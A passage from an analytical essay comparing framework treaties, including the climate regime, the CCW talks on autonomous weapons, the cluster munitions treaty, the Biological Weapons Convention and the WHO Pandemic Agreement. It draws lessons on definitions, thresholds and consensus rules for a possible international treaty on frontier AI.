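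Critics say this froze a political divide and let emerging economies put off commitments. Stoddard and colleagues reply that the convention had clear procedures for reviewing the lists, so the inflexibility was political rather than a design fault. They are probably right that a better clause would not have made China or India accept a Kyoto target. But letting each country decide for itself whether to take on more duties is also a design choice, and one that is unlikely to get many countries to do so.

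The Paris negotiators dropped the lists. Every country now has to make a contribution, but Stoddard and colleagues point out that the developed countries' commitments became weaker in return.

It would be safer for an AI treaty to assign duties by a test than to name the countries that host frontier developers. For example, a duty could apply to any country where a company trains a model above the threshold. The ozone negotiators did something like this when they tied developing countries' extra time to low consumption. Drafters may want to name countries because the list would be very short at present, but a list would give developers a reason to move to a country not on it.

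### Why the cuts came so late

An obvious objection to framework conventions is that vague duties let governments appear to act while doing nothing for years. The climate regime looks like good evidence for this. Stoddard and colleagues calculate that people released 872 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels between 1990 and 2019, compared with 804 billion in the previous 240 years. Annual emissions were about 60 per cent higher in 2018 than in 1990.

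Their review attributes only a small part of this failure to the design of the treaties. They find that criticisms of the country lists, the weak arrangements for finance, the consensus rule and the choice between binding targets and voluntary pledges have "some explanatory value", but that deliberate political strategy, unequal power and a lack of leadership mattered more. The fossil fuel industry lobbied to hold back some governments, oil exporters stalled the talks, and the United States did more than any other country to undermine action. Rich countries also failed to deliver the cuts and money they had promised, which gave poorer countries little reason to trust them.

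Kyoto's targets were specific, and the countries bound by them complied fully. Emissions rose anyway, because the targets were small and covered too few countries. This suggests that vague wording was not the main problem, and the review does not single it out as a cause.

The review's verdict warrants some caution. Its two lead authors preferred co-authors who could challenge orthodox views, so the emergence of power as the common thread is not very surprising. Depledge is also one of the 23 authors, so her account of the voting rule does not independently support the review.

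Bothe, writing in 2003, put more weight on ordinary economics, starting with free-riding. If a country produces 5 per cent of the world's emissions and cuts them by a fifth, it pays the whole cost, but world emissions fall by only 1 per cent and most of the benefit goes to other countries. Each government would therefore rather have the others act. The cost also falls heavily on old and inefficient industries. Countries' interests differed from the start, too. Small islands wanted deep cuts, oil exporters wanted to keep selling oil, and developing countries feared that they would have to give up industrialising.

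The negotiators tried to design the treaty to reduce the cost of cutting emissions. The United States insisted on emissions trading, which lets a country buy allowances where cuts are cheapest. Kyoto included it, but the American government still judged the cost too high.

These explanations mostly overlap. Free-riding gives every government a reason to hesitate, but it does not explain why Europe and the United States, both rich, took such different positions. Lobbying and domestic politics explain that better. Lobbying was worth paying for because the costs of cutting emissions fell on particular industries. The oil exporters fought over rule 42 because their interests conflicted with those of other countries, and that fight left a flaw in the treaty's design. The ozone treaties used the same two-step method and moved quickly, so the method alone cannot explain what held the climate talks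 back.

The incentives could be worse for frontier AI in one respect. A country that cuts emissions alone pays for a benefit that others share, but a country that restrains its AI developers alone may also fall behind a rival in trade and defence. But an agreement among the few countries that host leading developers would cover most of the problem, and a few governments can monitor one another more easily than nearly two hundred can.

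### The United States in and out of the regime

The United States ratified the convention in 1992 but never ratified Kyoto. The Clinton administration faced a hostile Senate, and the Bush administration announced that it would not seek ratification. Kyoto could enter into force only after at least 55 parties had ratified it, including developed countries that produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. This rule ensured that the protocol would not start without most of the large emitters. But once the United States had refused, the other countries could not reach 55 per cent without Russia, and Bothe noted how much this strengthened Russia's bargaining position. Russia ratified in November 2004. An AI protocol that required ratification by countries with most of the world's frontier computing power would give similar leverage to the countries that had not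 yet ratified.

American participation in the Paris Agreement has changed with the president. The United States joined in 2016, left during the first Trump administration and, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, rejoined on 19 February 2021. Its second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, a year after it gave notice (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2025). It has also given notice that it will leave the convention on 27 February 2027 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026).

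As of December 2026, the United States is still a party to the convention but not to Kyoto or Paris. Gelles and Friedman (2026) reported in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* that it sent no delegation to the November conference in Turkey, its second absence in a row. Some Democrats want the country to return to Paris, but only parties to the convention can join that agreement. Once the U.S. withdrawal from the convention takes effect, a future president would have to rejoin the convention before rejoining Paris.

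## The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons: a definition agreed, a protocol blocked

States have also used the framework design for weapons. In October 1980 they adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its main text sets out which armed conflicts the convention covers, how a state joins and how the parties can add to it, but bans nothing. The rules on weapons are in protocols, one for each kind of weapon.

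The CCW is the closest of the older treaties to a convention on AI, because its members have been discussing autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention, since 2014. In September 2026 the members agreed on a description of these weapons. In November they met to decide whether to negotiate a protocol, but opposition from Russia, the United States and Israel stopped them from committing to one.

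### One protocol per weapon

The convention's full title refers to weapons that may be "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects". This loose definition of its scope has lasted since 1980 because each protocol has its own technical definition.

| Protocol | Adopted | What it covers | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1980 | Weapons that injure mainly with fragments X-rays cannot detect | Never use them |
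| II | 1980, tightened in 1996 | Landmines, booby traps and similar devices | Follow limits on where and how to use them |
| III | 1980 | Weapons designed mainly to start fires or burn people | Never use them on civilians, or drop them from the air on targets among civilians |
| IV | 1995 | Lasers designed to blind people permanently | Never use or transfer them |
| V | 2003 | Unexploded and abandoned munitions | Clear them after the fighting and keep records |

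Protocol III shows a problem that can arise from defining a weapon by its designer's purpose. White phosphorus shells burn people severely, but armies buy them to make smoke or light, so they mostly fall outside the definition of incendiary weapons. Humanitarian groups have complained about this for years. The parties would need consensus to change the wording, and they have not changed it.

The laser protocol also relies on purpose, but adds a measurement. It bans lasers designed to blind permanently as at least one of their combat functions, and it defines blindness as sight worse than 20/200 with both eyes (at 20/200, a person must be 20 feet from something a healthy eye can make out at 200). The ban does not cover accidental blinding by range-finders and targeting lasers. Armies could therefore give up a weapon that few of them had and keep the lasers they used every day. The Pentagon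 had renounced blinding lasers a few weeks before the conference adopted the protocol. With autonomous weapons, the useful part is harder to separate from the part that people fear. The ability to attack without waiting for a human is valuable to an army because it lets a drone keep working when the enemy jams its radio link.

A government that joins the CCW must also accept at least two of its protocols but can choose which, so the rule resembles the one Gehring described for the Mediterranean and is easier to satisfy. A new protocol enters into force six months after 20 states have accepted it. The convention requires the parties to adopt new protocols the same way they adopted the convention itself, which they take to mean by consensus. The CCW's parties treat any objection as a veto, whereas the climate conference, which never adopted its voting rule, has sometimes overruled an objector.

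The parties to the CCW have not added a protocol since 2003. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) repeats the Guardian's statement that the CCW has passed no new laws regulating weapons in the past 30 years. This overlooks the 2003 protocol, Protocol V, but that protocol is about cleaning up after a war. The parties last restricted the use of a weapon in 1996, when they tightened the rules on mines.

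### Twelve years of expert meetings

The talks on autonomous weapons began with a modest mandate. In 2013, the parties asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts to "discuss the questions" that the technology raised, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The experts met every year from 2014. In 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the parties turned these meetings into a formal Group of Governmental Experts, whose reports also require consensus.

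The parties have since changed the group's mandate several times. According to the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), the group met that year under a decision of December 2021, in which the parties told it to "elaborate" possible measures by consensus. In 2023 they told it to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature". The group could use the existing protocols as examples, but the parties had not committed themselves to a new protocol. The 2023 mandate therefore left open both what an autonomous weapon is and whether the rules about it would be legally binding.

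The Netherlands, which chaired the group, began circulating a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it each session. Support for basing a treaty on it grew quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that 42 states called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025, and that more than 70 had done so a year later. The campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half of the 128 that must all agree under the consensus rule.

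In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended that states conclude a binding ban by 2026 on weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, as UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes. The expert group's mandate also ended in 2026, so the parties had to decide that year what to do next.

### The September characterization

Paragraph 25 of the group's final report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon and some technological components "operating together". The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and must do so "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

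Sources differ on when the group adopted the report. The United Nations' *Provisional agenda* (2026) scheduled the session to end on Friday 4 September. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! article by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, cites the report itself and gives that day as the date of adoption. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story in Arab News, has 128 countries agreeing on Saturday 5 September. The date of the report is therefore 4 September, and the talks probably ran past midnight, as they did again in November.

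The wording changed a good deal during drafting. In November 2024 the group provisionally accepted a description of systems that "identify and/or select" a target and then engage it. By December 2025 the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) required a system to identify, select and engage the target. If a soldier picks out a particular tank and a missile then finds and hits it without further help, the missile identifies the target but does not select it. It could therefore have met the 2024 description but would probably not meet the 2025 one. An earlier draft from 2026, which Sari (2026) quotes in a working paper, referred to "functionally integrated" components and did not mention loss of life.

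Sari's post discusses what the group lost by dropping "functionally integrated". Under the old wording, a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon could not work without it. A missile battery can use data from a military weather station but can fire without it, so the station was not part of the system. The new wording, "operating together", is looser. In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, one sensor may find a target, another confirm it and any of several launchers fire. These roles can change from one attack to the next, so nobody can say in advance which pieces make up the autonomous weapon.

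The word "capable" widens the description further. Sari points out that, read literally, it could cover equipment that merely *could* contribute to an attack. States might then have to review the lawfulness of a radar or a data-processing program that is not itself a weapon, because the 1977 additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires them to review each new weapon before they use it.

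The phrase about loss of life may have the opposite effect. Since around 1980, some warships have carried guns that, in automatic mode, detect incoming missiles and fire at them. Nobody dies if such a gun shoots down a missile, but many people die if it mistakes an airliner for one. Whether the description covers the gun therefore seems to depend on what it hits, unless the possibility of a death is enough. It is also unclear what "intervention" requires. An officer who switches on a system for six hours over a stretch of sea has made a decision about its targets, but is arguably not operating it when it fires.

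People also disagree about how much the September text settled. Sari calls the report a diplomatic breakthrough because the group formulated a set of elements by consensus, but the post's title asks whether this was "consensus without agreement". The chair had told delegates that the new formula kept the meaning of the old one while avoiding terms that delegations understood differently, but Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. The chair's explanation also suggests that the group reached consensus by removing the words that had exposed a disagreement, which let delegations accept the sentence without settling what it covered.

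Governments can also accept a description more easily when it creates no obligations, and paragraph 25 does not require them to do anything about the weapons it describes. Schwab and colleagues found something similar in domestic AI policy, where non-binding texts defined general-purpose AI more readily than binding ones did.

### Five days in November

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 with two plans for a treaty before it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending in a draft protocol that year. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the responsible committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).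 Such resolutions pass by majority, so the vote measured support but did not test whether countries were willing to be bound by a treaty.

NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that Russia, which opposed a treaty, delayed the conference on the first day by objecting to its agenda, and that the United States, also an opponent, then proposed spending five years discussing optional guidelines. By the middle of the week, nearly a hundred states supported a treaty, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

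The most detailed account of what followed is by Magnus Løvold of the Lex International Fund, who wants a treaty and is scathing about the CCW. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Løvold describes how the proposed mandate shrank:

| When | What the draft mandate proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
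| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

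The "framework protocol", which lasted only a few hours, would have postponed the hard duties in the same way as the convention had. It would have specified and codified the humanitarian law that already applied to these weapons, described ways of carrying it out and, "where appropriate", developed further rules. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report from that Friday, quotes a draft under which states would "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures". Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was. If states had adopted it, they would have had a binding text that mostly repeated their existing obligations, and they would have needed a new consensus to add anything to it.

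Russia still objected to the 2:00 text. According to Løvold, it would not accept the terms "negotiate" or "prohibitions and restrictions", and the head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. These talks took place behind closed doors, so we know Russia's reasons second-hand and mostly from its critics, but the outcome is not in doubt. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules.

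"Elaborate" is weaker than "negotiate", but it does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, acting on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced one in 2024. That mandate named a convention as the goal, whereas the CCW mandate names only "an instrument", which could be a protocol, a political declaration or a mixture. Dropping the word "protocol" during Friday night probably weakened the mandate more than dropping "negotiate" a few hours later.

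### What the governments wanted

Russia, the United States and Israel all opposed binding rules. Reuters reported that Russia spent the final day raising objections and proposing minor amendments. The American government largely prefers that each state impose its own controls under existing humanitarian law, according to Guardian reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). All three countries are big arms producers, and advocacy groups think they want more freedom to develop autonomous weapons. States that already expect to comply with humanitarian law as they interpret it would gain little from a new protocol and would face new limits.

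A government's military strength alone does not predict whether it supported a protocol. France, Germany and Italy have large armies and arms industries, yet they supported one and were among 50 states that called in October for a strict negotiating mandate. Britain did not sign that statement.

Some participants defended the result. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a "significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, whose government had co-sponsored the one-year plan, said on the Friday that leaving with no deal would be terrible for the world.

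Supporters of the new mandate have an argument. The 2023 mandate called for elements of an instrument, while the new one calls for the instrument itself by a set date. The expert group can now draft articles, and by 2028 there could be a text that a government would have to reject openly. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had urged states to draft binding rules within a year, still regretted the outcome, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. The critics seem closer to the truth on the point that matters most for a framework convention, which is whether the result will be law. The parties left that open in 2023 and again three years later, and every state kept its veto over the answer.

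### Did the missing definition cause the stalemate?

People who follow these talks have often blamed the lack of a definition. Robert Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense, wrote in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that it had "hampered" the discussions. The complaint was reasonable, because delegations can't usefully discuss a ban if one pictures a humanoid soldier and another a missile-defence gun. A government may also hesitate to start negotiating if it fears that the result will outlaw equipment it already relies on.

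The events of 2026 fit this explanation poorly. The parties agreed on a description in September but, eleven weeks later, failed to agree to negotiate. In accounts of the November conference, the disputed words are "negotiate", "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions", none of which depends on what counts as an autonomous weapon. A government worried mainly about scope could have accepted negotiations and then used its veto to push for a narrow definition.

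The September text was ambiguous enough to leave the definition partly unsettled, and Sari expects the open questions to return in any future negotiations. But negotiators normally settle such questions while they write the treaty. In 1995, for example, the parties to the CCW banned blinding lasers with a definition that they fixed in the protocol itself. The lack of a definition also did not prevent all agreement on autonomous weapons. As Work also notes, the parties agreed in 2019 that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on using these weapons, and the discussion moved on from there.

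Some governments' reluctance to be bound probably also delayed the definition. A state that does not want to be bound has good reason to keep asking what the treaty would cover, and a consensus rule lets it do so indefinitely. States agreed on a definition once the report imposed no duties and its wording no longer forced anyone to choose a side. The missing definition did slow the talks and gave reluctant governments a respectable reason for delay, but agreeing on one did not change what those governments wanted.

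Over twelve years, experts in the CCW produced a description, but the harder question of whether to accept limits at all remained unresolved. This matters for the proposal to agree on AI principles first and define frontier AI later, because its supporters tend to treat the definition as the obstacle and expect better science and more time to remove it.

### How cluster munitions left the CCW

Cluster munitions are bombs, shells and rockets that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. Many of these submunitions fail to explode when they land, then kill civilians years later. In November 2006, at the CCW's Third Review Conference, a group of states asked for a mandate to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions. The conference agreed only to more expert discussions. Norway then announced that it would hold talks outside the CCW, open to anyone who wanted to take part.

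In February 2007, 46 states meeting in Oslo promised that by the end of 2008 they would conclude a binding treaty banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". They had not agreed on which ones those were, so they too settled the principle before the definition. Unlike in the CCW, they had already decided on a binding ban, and they meant to finish the definition before anyone signed.

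It took them fifteen months. The rules for the final conference, in Dublin in May 2008, allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, though in the end the 107 participating states adopted the text without voting. The treaty defines a cluster munition as one designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It exempts a munition if it meets all of these conditions:

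- it contains fewer than ten submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms
- each can detect and engage a single target
- each has an electronic mechanism to destroy itself
- each has an electronic feature to deactivate itself

An artillery shell that scatters 88 simple grenades is therefore illegal. A shell that releases two heavy, sensor-guided submunitions is legal if they have both electronic safeguards. Germany had a weapon of the second kind, and the exemption let it join without giving that weapon up. The participants were as self-interested in bargaining over definitions as states had been in Geneva, but they had accepted a ban and a deadline, so they pursued their interests in the details. An inspector can also check whether a shell meets the definition by taking it apart, which would not work for a definition based on what software can do.

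The stricter terms of the cluster munitions treaty limited its membership. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out, as did Brazil, which produces cluster munitions and is now among the seven states pressing for a treaty on autonomous weapons. With American support, states continued to negotiate a weaker protocol under the CCW. The 2011 draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones. About 50 states, most of them already committed to the stricter treaty, refused to accept it. Because the CCW decides by consensus, this time their refusal blocked a protocol that the military powers wanted.

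The cluster munitions treaty entered into force in 2010 and has more than 100 members, who met in Laos in the autumn of 2026 (Fruet 2026, *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*). By the end of 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stocks, nearly 1.5 million munitions. The treaty's influence on countries outside it is more doubtful. The last American manufacturer stopped making the weapons in 2016, but Russia and Ukraine have used them since 2022, the United States sent its own to Ukraine in 2023, and Lithuania left the treaty in 2025.

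Løvold argues that states serious about autonomous weapons should now take the same route. They could, and no other AI treaty would prevent it, since the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence. A treaty without Russia, the United States and Israel would still bind the armies of the states that joined, and might make the weapons harder to sell or defend in public. This route suits frontier AI less well. A state can carry out a ban on cluster munitions by destroying its own stockpile, which removes weapons that could have killed someone. But most governments have no frontier developer to restrain, so a treaty among willing states would have to act on what its members control, such as their data centres and what their companies and agencies buy.

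## Biological weapons and pandemics: texts left for later

In 1972 governments banned biological weapons through the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which gave nobody the job of checking for them. The treaty entered into force without a system for checking, and its members have never managed to add one. In 2025 governments adopted the World Health Organization (WHO) Pandemic Agreement before settling its rules for sharing viruses and vaccines. The agreement cannot open for signature until states settle those rules, so as of December 2026 it binds nobody.

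The BWC is closer to a stand-alone treaty, with a full ban from the start, while the Pandemic Agreement provides for a conference of the parties and for later annexes and protocols. In both cases negotiators put off a contested technical part, but only the negotiators of the Pandemic Agreement, in 2025, did much to make sure it would follow.

### A ban without a list

The BWC does not list specific germs. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* page, its members promise never to make, obtain or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes such as preventing disease. A laboratory may therefore keep a vial of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but it could not justify keeping a tonne of the same bacteria dried and milled into powder.

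This definition by purpose still works well because it covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production", including methods that nobody had thought of in 1972. In August 2026 Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, told BWC delegates about recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. If someone made such a virus as a weapon, the ban would cover it without amendment. By contrast, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol had to amend their list of gases to add a single one.

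Outsiders, however, cannot see a country's purpose. A freezer full of pathogens looks much the same in a vaccine programme and a weapons programme, and the BWC has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a breach can consult that country or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. The Soviet Union helped write the ban and then ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

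The Biological Weapons Convention provided for a conference to review the treaty after five years, but it set no mandate or date for talks on verification. It did oblige members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which includes inspections and lists of controlled chemicals, followed in 1993.

### Whether to count the germs

In 1994 the members held a special conference and created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. Russia made its support conditional on the group's mandate including "definitions of terms and objective criteria", which the group then argued about for years. The table of contents of a draft from the late 1990s, the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Rolling text of a Protocol to the Convention*, has square brackets around the headings for definitions, lists of agents, equipment and thresholds, so delegations had not even agreed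 to include those sections. Ukraine submitted a paper on threshold quantities in 1997, and Russia was still submitting papers on definitions and criteria in June 1999.

Lists and thresholds define in advance what counts as a violation, which a government will want to know if a protocol lets foreign inspectors into its laboratories. They also give inspectors something to measure, whereas "no justification for peaceful purposes" is a judgment about motives.

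Opponents, mostly Western governments, feared that a list would narrow the ban. Governments might treat any agent missing from the list as allowed, and a weapons programme could choose or engineer an unlisted one. Quantity thresholds were worse because germs multiply. Suppose a laboratory holds 1 milligram of bacteria that double every half hour. With enough nutrients, twenty doublings over ten hours could in principle increase the stock about a million times, to a kilogram. An inspector who found a laboratory below a limit of, say, 5 grams would therefore learn very little about how much it could have by the next morning. A vaccine maker might also have good reason to exceed the limit.

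Another proposal would have defined the weapons themselves. In a set of drafts for the protocol, the BWC Ad Hoc Group included a bracketed definition of a biological weapon as one "specifically designed to cause disease, death, harm", next to the 1972 wording. On its own, the new phrase would have let a government claim that its bulk store of bacteria had not yet been designed as a weapon.

The negotiators avoided much of this problem by narrowing the list's purpose. In the chairman's draft, a list of agents would help determine which facilities had to declare their work. A facility that worked with listed agents might have to file a declaration and accept a visit, but the ban would still cover all agents, listed or not. AI negotiators could similarly prohibit certain dangerous activities in general terms and use a compute threshold only to decide which developers have to report. If the threshold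 became outdated, some developers would avoid reporting, but they would still be subject to the prohibition.

### The collapse in 2001

On 30 March 2001 the group's chairman, Ambassador Tibor Tóth of Hungary, circulated a complete text with compromises on the disputed points. Rissanen (2001) reported in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* that the next session, in April and May, ended with applause and "some sense of accomplishment". Only one session remained before the deadline.

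On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told that session that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. The United States argued that the protocol would not make cheating much easier to detect and would expose the secrets of its biodefence programme and drug companies. In 2010 Mahley added that the Chemical Weapons Convention had been an "albatross" around the neck of the talks, because many of the most committed Western delegations had used it as their model. Dando and Whitby (2025), who quote him, think his later account is consistent with the 2001 statement, but note that it describes a much more complicated situation inside the American administration, which contributed to the failure.

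The argument over lists lasted years, but it did not cause the protocol to fail. By 2001 the chairman had a workable compromise on the lists. The United States objected to the whole approach, so a better list would not have resolved its objection. The talks on autonomous weapons reached a similar point in 2026, when states agreed on a description but could not agree to negotiate.

The Ad Hoc Group and its 1994 mandate still formally exist, because other members refused when the United States tried to terminate the mandate in December 2001. In 2014 Russia sent members a questionnaire asking whether they would support a protocol based on the mandate, even if some members stayed out. By late July it had replies from 28 states, according to The Trench's *Days of Future Past*, but no negotiations followed. A clause in the October 2025 draft report of the members' current working group leaves the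 1994 mandate untouched (BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025)).

### Five working days left

Members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when a review conference set up this working group to look at seven topics. The group works by consensus and must report to the next review conference in 2027. By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report. Their last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December.

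That percentage makes the result look better than it is, because the group's practice allows members to abandon any paragraph they have accepted if the whole report fails. On the first day of the August session, some delegations declined to confirm wording they had already agreed to in informal talks. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and that the United States questioned the term "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

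Even if the talks succeed in December, verification will be left for later. The draft would create one body to advise on science and another to promote international cooperation, but for verification it proposes only a further working group. In August, delegates were still discussing whether that group could consider binding arrangements. The best available outcome is therefore a mandate to continue discussing a verification protocol, a quarter of a century after the earlier one collapsed.

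If the report fails, members may not try again soon. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned on the last day of the August session that the whole process "risks imploding". Richard Guthrie, an observer who writes the CBW Events reports, doubts that many states would pay for four more years of unproductive talks. In *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026), he mentions that a few delegates already wonder whether a different forum would be better. He suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

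But Guthrie also thinks the BWC, though unfinished, played a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading in the way many commentators feared. The treaty now has 189 members. The ban has clearly been worth having, although it could do little about a determined cheat, as the Soviet programme shows.

### A treaty that nobody can sign yet

WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after three years of negotiations. A committee had approved it the day before with 124 votes in favour, none against and 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The United States had announced in January that it was leaving WHO, and it had stopped taking part in the talks.

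The hardest part of the agreement was a bargain over sharing pathogens and the products made from them. Countries that detect a dangerous new virus would quickly share samples of it and its genetic sequence, which is often enough for a laboratory to start designing a vaccine. In return, manufacturers would share some of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Article 12 of the agreement (WHO (2025)) establishes this Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) system but leaves most of the rules to an annex. The annex has to define which pathogens the system covers, which manufacturers count as participants and what legal form the duties take.

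Negotiators did set one target in advance. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer is to offer WHO 20 per cent of its production as it comes off the line, with at least half of that share donated. A company making 50 million doses a month would offer about 10 million, at least 5 million of them free and the rest at affordable prices.

Article 31 is unusual in that it opens the agreement for signature only after the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, has adopted the annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. Because the annex will be an integral part of the agreement, a government cannot ratify one without the other, whereas framework conventions usually let a government join the parent treaty and ignore the protocol.

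As a second, narrower safeguard, Article 12 requires all elements of the PABS system to start operating at the same time, so countries cannot be required to hand over samples under the system while its vaccine provisions are still under discussion.

Developing countries had reason to want such guarantees. In the COVID-19 pandemic, many shared samples and data, then waited for vaccines that richer countries had bought up. If the agreement had entered into force first, they would have had to strengthen their disease surveillance, as richer countries wanted, without knowing what they would get in return.

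In its resolution, WHO (2025), the Assembly also gave a new working group a year, until May 2026, to submit the annex. In case a pandemic came first, it urged governments to act on the agreement voluntarily.

### The argument over contracts

The working group missed the deadline and on 1 May 2026 agreed to ask for more time. This cast doubt on when the treaty could take effect, according to Reuters' *WHO Delays Pandemic Treaty Amid Pathogen Sharing Dispute* (2026). Later that month the Assembly extended the talks by up to a year. It could still hold a special session before the end of 2026 if the annex was ready sooner, as Brazil and Botswana hoped. The European Union expected the work to last until May 2027.

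Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79*, blame the delay mainly on developed countries' reluctance to make users sign a binding contract when they obtain a pathogen or its sequence. They write for Third World Network, an advocacy group that takes the developing countries' side, but the statements they quote clearly show what those countries wanted. India, Nigeria, Pakistan and many others said that a promise to share vaccines is worth little without a contract, because a company that has already downloaded the sequence has no reason to sign one. Pakistan also wanted to end anonymous access to sequence data, since nobody can enforce an obligation against an unknown user.

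Developed countries spoke mostly of compromise. Norway said it wanted both fairer access to vaccines and a strong environment for research. The concern about research has some merit, because scientists are used to downloading sequences freely, and a registration system that slows them down in the first days of an outbreak could lead to more deaths. One proposal would have allowed both open and controlled access. Pakistan dismissed this as a way to protect the commercial privileges of a few manufacturers, and it is hard to see why a company would choose controlled access if open access provided the same data.

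Some delegations worried that the annex would be declared finished with difficult questions still unresolved. Namibia insisted that the contracts could not be left to the future conference of the parties. Article 31 requires states to adopt an annex, but they could adopt a vague one and postpone those questions again.

### Two words in a definition

In September the negotiators turned to the meaning of "pathogen with pandemic potential". They already had a general definition, which covers any pathogen that could spread steadily among humans and cause a pandemic emergency. The difficulty was deciding which pathogens met it. Some governments favoured a list and others a risk assessment. According to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, they came to accept that they needed both a list for known pathogens and criteria for new ones.

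Countries then disagreed over how to join the general definition to the list and criteria. Most developed countries wanted the definition to cover pathogens "including" those two groups, which would leave room for others. Many developing countries wanted "comprised of", which would limit it to them.

Each side's preferred wording depends on what it expects to give and receive. A wider definition gives laboratories access to more pathogens, but the guaranteed share of vaccines applies only in a full pandemic emergency. Some developed countries wanted samples of pathogens that cause smaller outbreaks but would not commit to sharing products in those outbreaks. One delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that countries would not accept a duty to share at the early stages without contracts and benefits at those stages. If vaccines came with every covered pathogen, delegates from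 developing countries would have good reason to want more pathogens covered.

Negotiators on frontier AI should expect the same. A country may argue for a high or low compute threshold on technical grounds when its real concern is what the threshold would oblige it to do. It would then be hard to settle the definition first, even with excellent science, because governments cannot tell which definition they want until they know what duties it would bring.

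The next formal round ran from 2 to 13 November. Anne-Claire Amprou, a French ambassador who had helped lead the talks on the agreement itself, joined the working group's leadership at the start of the round (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). When the round ended, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Member states reaffirmed May 2027 as their target (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026), so a special session in 2026 now looks very unlikely.

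### Unfinished or unopened

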